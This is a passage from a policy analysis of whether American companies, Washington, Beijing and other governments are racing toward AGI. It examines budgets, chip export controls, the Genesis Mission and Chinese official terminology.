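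Two pieces of evidence suggest that it isn't all necessity. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the United States tightened its chip controls, so China's openness did not begin as a response to them. And when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports in order to favour its own chipmakers. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have let its companies buy as many as they could. (Rendall and colleagues make the matching point about Washington: a government set on winning such a race would not keep loosening its controls.)

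The H200 decision doesn't settle the matter, because Beijing may expect to compete for decades and might accept less computing power now so that it can make its own chips later. Chan calls China's push for self-sufficiency in chips "Manhattan Project-like". Such a push would fit a patient pursuit of AGI, but also a general wish not to depend on the United States.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

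The other alternative compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies that nearly every industry found uses for and changed around. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interviewer remarks that it is hard to say anybody won the electricity race. Countries gained from electricity by using it well, and they didn't need to have invented it.

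RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that national security circles in the United States are preparing for the wrong race. They expect a race to AGI that will be over within a few years. The paper expects a long competition over the diffusion of AI, and proposes a national strategy for it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest explanation of why the marathon might be slow. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve very quickly while adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change their routines, train their staff, satisfy regulators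 and find out what goes wrong. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam power with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity.

If this is right, a company that reached AGI a few months early would still have to wait for everyone else to reorganise, and its rivals would use the time to catch up. AGI would then be a poor reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a hurry. The simplest remaining explanation for the spending is that companies want to win and keep customers. Better models sell, each additional user needs inference compute, and a company that runs out of capacity loses customers to rivals with capacity to spare.

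Some officials in Washington have adopted parts of this view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", although he said this months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Phenomenal World (2025) links the new enthusiasm for exporting American AI to companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under chip controls and were looking for sales abroad.

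### Does slow adoption explain the spending?

Recent progress makes it harder to argue that AGI is far off. In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption could still hold, because a hospital with access to a highly capable model has to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

A better objection is that AI could spread slowly through the economy and still speed up AI research at the handful of companies that matter in a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues accept that procurement and production may hold back the wider economy. They also suggest that AI may already be in the early stages of improving itself, because coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. An AI company can start using its own coding agent on the day it is finished, without the regulatory approval or staff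 retraining that a hospital might need.

Slow adoption elsewhere would limit what the winner could do with its lead, but anyone who expected the lead to keep growing would still have a reason to race.

The customer view is also hard to reconcile with slow adoption. If adoption takes decades, present customers can't explain why four hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, a total that Chan gives in both his testimony and his article. The total doesn't establish the article's claim that American companies are spending in the hope of creating human-level AI. The companies may be finding customers much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, or may be building for sales they expect much later. Someone who believes both that adoption is slow and that customers drive the spending has to say which, and the answer can be checked against orders and revenue. If neither is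 true, the hope of AGI and overoptimism become more plausible explanations.

Even excellent revenue wouldn't rule out a race, because sales can pay for one. A company might sell $30 billion of AI services a year and spend $15 billion of that running models for its customers. It could then put the other $15 billion, plus $10 billion from investors, into training models that it hopes will lead to AGI. Sales would cover three-quarters of its total spending, so it would look like an ordinary growing business. But its customers, who may not care about AGI, would have paid for 60% of the $25 billion it spent on trying to build it.

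Even inside a company, the two motives often can't be separated, since a single training run can produce both next year's product and a step toward AGI. They can be told apart only when they conflict, as they might when a company has to choose between using scarce chips to serve waiting customers and using them for an experiment with no planned product.

There is also some evidence that talk about AGI and China attracts investment. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the US–China race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds", which would mean that talk of a race increases spending even though there is no real race. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund soon after publishing his essays. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This is direct evidence that investors back his predictions, but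 the sum is tiny next to $650 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the much larger example of Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project. Its backers justify it by the need to stay competitive, but that doesn't show whether they would have built it anyway.

In another passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that some people will push their country to win a race to AGI, while others will think AGI is a fantasy but still want to stay ahead in AI as an important but ordinary technology. Both groups may support some of the same policies. Together, they could build as much as a country united in wanting AGI.

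### Where the views disagree about facts

These views can be compatible. The historian Ferguson (2026) thinks two races are happening at once, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A race among companies could also become a race between countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about the "dangerous fiction" because Americans' insistence that China is already racing might lead it to start, which would make his own description of China out of date.

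Still, the three views lead to different expectations about several things that people can at least partly observe:

| Question | If the countries are racing to AGI | If American companies are racing to AGI | If the money follows customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do China's leaders want from AI? | AGI, before the United States has it | Mainly growth and wide use | Mainly growth and wide use |
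| What would Chinese labs do with many more advanced chips? | Train the largest models they could | Some might chase AGI, but without a national push | Serve more users and build what sells |
| How do American companies use scarce chips? | Research comes first, with government support | Research comes first, even when customers are waiting | Paying customers come first, and research has to earn its share |
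| What makes American companies speed up? | Chinese advances | Advances by other American companies | Orders, prices and lost customers |
| What happens if sales disappoint? | Governments help to keep frontier research going | Companies protect frontier research for as long as investors let them | Frontier research shrinks along with everything else |
| Where does AI have its largest early effects? | In research and military power | In AI research at the leading companies | In ordinary work, and slowly |

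Disappointing sales would be the most informative of these, because they would force companies to show what they were willing to give up. While sales keep growing, a company can use the same chips to serve its customers and pursue AGI, so it has little need to show which matters more.

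## What Washington and other governments outside China say and fund

Public budgets are easier to interpret than company accounts because governments have no AI customers to keep, so demand can't explain their spending the way it may explain a company's. In the United States, two consecutive administrations have said they must beat China at AI, but have meant different things by it.

### Two ideas of winning

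Officials under President Biden came closer to believing in a race to AGI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more people in policy circles began to fear that a rival would reach AGI first and to think that AGI would arrive suddenly. Officials concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting there first, and that restricting its access to chips was the best way to do it.

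The evidence for this reasoning comes mostly from background conversations and later reporting. In public, the Commerce Department justified its first chip controls, issued a month before ChatGPT's release, by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons and surveillance. The private reasoning is still fairly good evidence, since officials had less to gain from offering it than executives do from warning Congress about China.

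President Trump still described AI as a race but changed what counts as winning. *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. By this definition, a country wins when other countries use its chips, models and software. The United States could therefore win without building AGI, or build AGI first and still lose because most of the world's offices used free Chinese models.

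The plan's recommendations mostly fit that definition. They include fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI, and exports of complete American technology packages. Trump's advisers Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks also doubted that AGI was close. Sacks wrote on X in August 2025 that the leading models were clustering at similar levels, with none pulling away, a view that gives little reason to spend heavily on being first.

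Trump sounds more intent on racing than his advisers do. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same speech as a promise to keep racing for undisputed leadership.

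Trump's remarks are the best public evidence that Washington is racing, because he refused to slow down and cited China as his reason. They also count against the view that companies invented the race to avoid regulation, since executives were asking for restraint and he was the one who raised China. But the remarks don't show whether the race is for AGI or for a large share of the world market.

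On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". New federal documents may now use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI work, such as the Agriculture Department's crop research, so the term alone doesn't show an interest in superintelligence.

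### What federal AI research pays for

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the fullest official count of AI research. It covers research that agencies classify as AI and the AI portion of other computing research, and the table adds the two together. A federal fiscal year begins in October and is named for the year in which it ends.

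| AI research | 2024, final appropriations | 2025, estimated from appropriations | 2026, requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the Pentagon | $3.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $3.9 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

The first two columns show what Congress allowed agencies to commit, which can differ from what they spent that year. The third shows what the president asked for, and Congress may have provided more.

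Still, a president who wanted the United States to reach AGI first would be unlikely to request a third less money for AI research. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the drop partly to agencies' tendency to fund more than they requested in high-priority areas, and partly to the administration's search for savings. The first explanation would apply to other research too, yet the Congressional Research Service calculates that the request for all federal research was only 6% below the 2025 level. About two-thirds of the drop in AI research came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), where the administration wanted large cuts to computing research in general and did not protect AI enough to spare it.

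The NIH funds the most federal AI research, about $1.3 billion in 2025, well ahead of the Pentagon. Most of that pays for medical research that uses AI or large datasets. Some federal money supports work on learning, planning and reasoning, which could contribute to AGI, but the budget has no separate figure for that work. A generous estimate that counted all AI research at the NSF and DARPA would come to $1.2 billion for 2025. The council also writes that federal research "intentionally complements industry investments", which suggests that agencies are trying not to duplicate what frontier companies do.

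### The Pentagon and national computing

Research is only part of what the Pentagon spends on AI. Its 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Its clearest spending on frontier AI was a set of contracts announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. These contracts supported the companies, but the Pentagon was a customer buying access to their models and help in using them.

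For 2027 the Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a programme that had received nothing in 2025 or 2026. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, the whole sum depends on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures outside the annual spending bills. The military could use its own computers to train frontier models, although running existing models on secret data is a more obvious use.

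Civilian agencies also own powerful computers. According to the council's figures, federal spending on high-end computing infrastructure and its applications came to about $1.9 billion in 2025, but agencies counted only $230 million of it as AI research, an amount the table already includes. In 2024, the NSF began a pilot of a shared national AI research resource, partly with computing that companies donated. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version.

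The Energy Department has larger plans. It requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to set up several AI supercomputers, FedScoop reports. It had already announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, the larger with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A computer of that size could train a very capable general-purpose model, which makes it the nearest thing in the public record to a federal AGI facility. The department says the computer is for science, and industry is investing in the machines alongside the government.

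These sums are tiny next to private spending. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $155 for every dollar of federal AI research in 2025. Adding the $13.4 billion for autonomy, both infrastructure requests for 2027, and the over $5 billion that agencies have pledged to the Genesis Mission programme would bring the federal total to about $28 billion, or 4% of the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. Even that total is inflated, because it combines several years, counts some money twice and treats requests as if Congress had granted them.

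### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes an effort to connect federal scientific data with the most advanced American AI. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the order compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

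In July 2026 Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), though a commitment does not mean Congress has appropriated the money. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Much of the mission therefore seems to redirect existing science budgets toward AI.

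AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, itemises some of the pledge:

- Over $250 million from the Energy Department for a first round of research awards.
- Over $200 million from the Pentagon for 2026, and over $1.3 billion for 2027.
- Over $100 million from NASA during the next few years.

These items total about $1.9 billion. Roughly 70% of that is Pentagon money for fiscal year 2027, for which Congress had not yet passed any spending bills.

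The Energy Department had announced $320 million in awards the previous December. IFP found that most of the department's early Genesis money came from its regular appropriations. The 2025 tax law had also provided $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

The House preferred to spend more than the administration on science in general and less on AI supercomputers. When IFP was writing, the House had signalled that it would not provide the $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, and the Senate was still deciding. The administration also wanted to cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, even though the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes AI, and Genesis in particular, a main focus of that office. The House spending bill would instead give the office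 $8.5 billion, according to the House Science Committee.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners have pledged over $800 million more. This is not public money, and some of it comes as services rather than cash. Google offered $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, and GovCon Wire reports that IBM will provide up to $50 million in access to quantum computers.

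The mission mostly applies AI to science, and none of its published challenges is to build AGI. They include finding cures for childhood cancers, running the electricity grid more cheaply, designing parts for nuclear weapons and tracing the origin of biological threats. Some, such as a project to design better chips, could help with AGI indirectly. For its most capable general-purpose models, the mission relies on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

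No federal budget or programme described here funds the Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI that the US–China commission recommended in 2024. At its peak, the original Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of the country's economic output, which would now be more than $120 billion a year. It also had one goal, while IFP counted 26 challenges in the Energy Department's version of Genesis. The first Genesis awards went to 278 projects. The largest received $60 million, about a fifth of the total, and the others will get less than $1 million each on average.

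A secret AGI programme is possible but would be hard to hide. To compete with the leading companies, it would need hundreds of thousands of scarce chips, a large power supply, and researchers whose departure those companies would notice.

### Stargate and help in kind

The large sums announced at the White House are often private money. The day after his inauguration in 2025, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, which was to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The initial investors were those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The announcement included no federal money. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, before Trump's election, so his administration cannot have prompted that part of the project.

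The government offered to help companies build data centres. Trump promised to use emergency powers to get electricity for Stargate. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites where companies could build them. One was Savannah River in South Carolina, where by July 2026 the nuclear weapons agency had picked a contractor for an AI data centre and energy project. The administration has also kept tariffs off many computers and chips. When it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted those for American data centres.

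Government help such as tax breaks doesn't appear in the AI research budget, and it may be worth more than that entire budget. The 2025 tax law, for example, lets any business deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $100 billion of chips can pay up to $21 billion less tax in the first year. It pays more in later years, when it has no deductions left for those chips, but it benefits from having the money sooner. A few years' use of $21 billion could easily be worth over $1 billion, and the company gets that benefit whether it uses the chips for research or to run a shopping assistant.

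Washington could be racing toward AGI even though the federal budget for it is small. If private investors will pay for AGI, a government that wants it doesn't need to. It can provide land and electricity, hold back regulation, and let companies build it. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar approach. According to CSIS, American hopes for economic growth depend on frontier AI, and those hopes influence regulation, support for frontier companies and the building of infrastructure. CSIS regards this as a bet on AGI that could go badly wrong.

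But an administration could give the same help for ordinary economic reasons. CSIS calculates that, without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, so any president would want that investment to continue. Cheap land and quick permits also help a company that serves customers just as much as one that wants AGI. Chip exports are a better test of whether Washington is racing, because there helping American companies earn money conflicts with keeping ahead of China.

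### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The controls began as a fairly consistent attempt to slow China down. Since 2025 they have gone back and forth.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Tighter |
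| December 2024 | It adds advanced memory chips and more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | In its last days, the Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world and covering the parameters of the most advanced closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will withdraw Biden's worldwide rule | Looser |
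| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2025 | It suspends for a year a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries, as part of a trade truce with China | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government gets 25% | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department agrees to consider H200 sales case by case, with conditions | Looser |

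The decision about the H200 matters most. The chip performs calculations about as fast as an H100, has more memory, and has around six times the raw computing power of the H20. Chinese companies could use it to train frontier models as well as to run them.

Sacks has argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a stronger reason to make its own. This could be right if the contest lasts for decades, because Nvidia would keep its customers and Chinese chipmakers would lose some of theirs. It makes much less sense if AGI is two or three years away and the first country to reach it will dominate. Chinese companies would use the chips within months, while any harm to Chinese chipmakers would take years to matter. A government that expected one country to win that soon would keep the chips at home, where American companies wanted more of them.

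Under Trump, Washington has acted as if it expects a long competition for markets, and Sacks also describes winning in terms of markets. It has been willing to trade some restrictions for benefits such as revenue and Chinese rare earth metals. Nvidia's lobbying may have influenced these decisions as much as any theory about AI. But if lobbying for chip sales can change the policy, being first to AGI is not the government's top priority.

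Some evidence points the other way. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from the December 2025 offer, so the policy was meant to preserve an American lead. The Action Plan calls for better enforcement of the controls. By July 2026 the administration had threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, according to a Bloomberg headline that AIP listed that month. These actions show that the government wants to stay ahead of China, which it could want with or without AGI.

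The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China, accepting lost sales for Nvidia and annoyance from allies that make chip equipment, and kept tightening the rules as companies found ways around them. That passes the test of sacrifice, although another motive, such as fear of better Chinese weapons, could also explain it. But the administration put little public money into reaching AGI. Its proposed AI-for-science programme, FASST, never got past planning, according to IFP. Officials seem to have cared more about keeping China from getting AGI first than about having the government build it.

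### Other governments

No other government outside China spends anything close to what the American companies do. These governments mostly aim their main programmes at independence, growth or adoption, and expect private investors to provide much of the money.

| Government | Main programme | Size | Main stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion target, about €50 billion of it public | Independence and growth |
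| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review | Growth and adoption |
| Japan | Support for chips and AI, November 2024 | Over ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030 | Growth and a secure supply of chips |
| South Korea | National AI budget | 9.4 trillion won proposed for 2027 | A place in the world's top three |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | About 104 billion rupees over five years | Access, adoption and Indian models |
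| United Arab Emirates | AI campus in Abu Dhabi, May 2025 | 5 gigawatts planned | New industry beyond oil |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company, May 2025 | About 6 gigawatts planned by 2034 | New industry beyond oil |

These figures aren't comparable, since some are annual budgets and others are hopes for the next decade. South Korea's proposed AI budget for 2027 is roughly $6.5 billion, more than the US government's AI research funding in any of the three years above, but it also covers chips and adoption. South Korea is the only one of these countries whose main programme clearly sets money aside for AGI, though the amount is very small.

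The European Union's plan includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, to train very large models. The European Commission justifies this frontier spending mainly by saying that Europe needs its own computing power and that smaller companies and researchers should be able to use it. Europe is reacting to the United States and China, but mostly because it wants to avoid depending on them.

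Britain has promised to increase its public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and has set up a unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Its best-known work on frontier AI is at the AI Security Institute, which tests other people's models instead of building its own. India's AI mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, subsidises chips for start-ups and researchers and supports models that work in Indian languages.

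Most of Japan's money goes to making chips, including through Rapidus, a company the government helped create. In June 2026, Japan also became the first foreign participant in the American Genesis Mission by launching a $1 billion partnership with the Energy Department, GovCon Wire reports.

The Gulf states have the least interest in keeping American companies out. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are partners in the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, called Stargate UAE, and Humain plans to sell computing power to foreign customers. Both the campus and Humain need American permission to import chips. Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI and xAI through MGX, and that money probably does more for the pursuit of AGI than anything the Emirates are building for themselves.

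## What Beijing says about AGI and what it funds

China's leaders often talk about AI but rarely mention AGI. Much of the disagreement about whether Beijing wants AGI is about how to read a few phrases in official documents, which use a Chinese term that has two meanings.

### The official phrases

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes the plan's mention of "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which refers to general AI as a subject for scientific research. Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment history of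 Chinese AI policy.

Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, in October 2018. He called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Jamestown thinks his remarks presupposed an ambition to build AGI, but acknowledges that he didn't use the term.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of AGI and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, says this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the Politburo meeting and explained that general-purpose AI, unlike specialised AI, can do several kinds of task. It said such systems were still at an early stage. Party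 media often clarify big announcements, so the article is decent evidence of what the Politburo meant.

In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. His language was competitive, but he was talking about the whole field, including chips, software and industrial uses. Jamestown calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal.

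AI Plus, the national programme for putting AI to use across the economy, followed in August. The State Council's text sets adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI agents, a new generation of smart devices and similar applications. China is to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. None of these targets mentions AGI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises the 2030 target as deploying applications across 90% of large parts of the economy, but the text doesn't specify what the 90% is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that the text also doesn't explain how to measure adoption and lets regions adapt the programme to local conditions.

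The most important phrase, "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", is in the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030. It appears in a section on improving models that also encourages work on AI agents, robots and systems of many cooperating AIs. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but that is true only if the phrase in the 2017 plan doesn't count.

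The plan uses weaker language for general AI, which it proposes to "explore" without giving a number or date, than for several other technologies. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It also gives figures for planned infrastructure, such as 500,000 advanced mobile base stations and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power.

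The plan also says, under brain research in a box on frontier science, that China will build "brain-inspired general intelligence systems", a phrase that people on both sides could cite more. "Build" is stronger than "explore", but the same box also covers nuclear fusion, a lunar research station and new drugs for children, so this is one scientific ambition among dozens.

### What the Chinese term means

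*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* is an ordinary word for "general-purpose" or "universal". The term can therefore also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include any chatbot that can both translate a letter and write a computer program. English speakers usually use different phrases for the two ideas.

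Elsewhere, the five-year plan uses *tongyong* in its ordinary sense of "general-purpose". It calls for a *tongyong* quantum computer, meaning one that isn't limited to a single kind of problem. Right after the phrase about exploring paths, it calls for *tongyong* large models to develop alongside models for particular industries. The *tongyong* models are ones like Alibaba's Qwen, which already exist.

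However, the 2026 phrase probably means something close to AGI. Chinese companies already release new general-purpose models every few weeks, so there is little need to explore paths to them. The phrase also resembles one in measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023, which called for "exploring new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. The 2023 Politburo statement more likely meant general-purpose AI, because the *People's Daily* explained it that way.

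This ambiguity weakens part of Jamestown's case. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Jamestown concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". But the ministry's term, *tongyong da moxing*, means general-purpose large models. Nearly every government with an AI policy wants those, so the term is weak evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Chinese speakers can avoid the ambiguity by using the English letters, as Alibaba's head, Wu Yongming, did when he called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

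### The case that AGI is a quiet priority

The better evidence for Jamestown's view comes from institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task is basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which would count as AGI under almost any definition. According to its brochure, BIGAI set up a state key laboratory for general AI with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city government mentioned her in its annual work report.

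Other places have programmes with general AI in their names. Anhui province has a three-year action plan for it, and helped run a competition in 2023 that attracted more than 300 teams. Some winners could get multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up locally. Inner Mongolia, which hosts large data centres, held its own competition for over 120 companies. In 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering fields including robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired AI. The competitions were about applications, so "general-purpose AI" is the more natural translation of their names, but Shanghai's programme is harder to classify.

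*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the most detailed argument. It describes two projects in Wuhan, a city with many universities and factories. In the first, which began in 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and the technology company Huawei supply AI to local industry. In the second, a Peking University institute is building a "large-scale social simulator" with Zhu as its chief scientist. The simulator models a city in three dimensions and fills it with simulated people, so that officials can test how a policy or a rumour might spread.

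Both projects draw on embodiment, the view of Zhu and others that AGI has to interact with a real or simulated world. Developers give the AI a set of values, in this case ones that suit the Communist Party. Those values motivate it to explore its surroundings, and it learns from what happens. As it improves, the city can use it for more things, which gives it more to learn from. According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers hope this cycle will eventually produce AGI, and they plan to extend the system to the rest of China.

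If so, it is a mistake to contrast diffusion with AGI. According to another CSET commentary, China is pursuing both at once and by several routes, including large language models, robots and brain-inspired systems. If Beijing expected AGI to emerge from machines working in factories and streets, it would put AI there, and AI Plus would look much as it does now.

That makes the theory hard to test, because spending on ordinary applications fits it as well as spending on research does. The Wuhan study also doesn't establish that national leaders share the developers' hopes. Hannas and colleagues write that the national government has AGI as a goal, but the endnote to that sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese research institutions. They do have some evidence of national support, since the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder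 of basic research, published a guide to AGI projects in 2025 that covers realistic simulations and human-like learning.

The projects were also small. In September 2024, Wuhan's AI computing centre, which hosts the automation institute's large model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops, shared among about 300 companies. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. If the centre's figure is also for 16-bit numbers, its capacity was equivalent to about 400 H100s.

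In October 2026 Zhu, who heads the country's best-known state-backed AGI institute, explained the national AI Plus policy to the public on a *People's Daily* programme. He focused on its uses. His examples, reported in People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), were an assistant that answers residents' requests in Chongqing, a model that adjusts machinery at an asphalt factory, and a weather warning service for poorer countries. He may still think that such work leads to AGI.

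### The case that the programme is practical

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think Beijing's main concern is spreading AI through what officials call the real economy. In mid-2025, before the State Council published its detailed text, Singer and Sheehan called AI Plus a "policy meme", a slogan that shows officials and companies what the leadership wants and helps them find money for it. Liaoning province responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Hospitals used DeepSeek's models to help plan treatments, and officials used them to look for missing people. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that other governments should treat China as a live experiment in rapid nationwide diffusion.

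In 2025 ChinaTalk set out the disagreement as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer's best argument is that DeepSeek changed what Chinese leaders thought possible. Within weeks of its success, its head, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He also called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

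The sceptic's best argument is that Chinese officials would surely have asked for more computing power than they did if they thought their leaders had ordered a race to AGI. After the Politburo mentioned AGI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. The larger of the US Energy Department's planned machines at Argonne will have about a hundred times as many chips.

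The sceptic also points to censorship. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it to the public. This shows that Beijing would give up some speed for political control, which a racing government would not do. But the rules delayed products more than research, and regulators have since become quicker. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies registered 238 generative AI services with the internet regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

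ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, and found no central AGI project. It said this could change, and that the signs would be a new tone in public statements and a radical concentration of resources. The tone has changed a little since then, because the five-year plan now mentions general AI, but resources are easier to check than tone.

### What the public money buys

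Public money for AI in China comes from national research programmes, investment funds, state banks and local governments. The sums in the table cover different periods, and some are loans, so they can't be added up.

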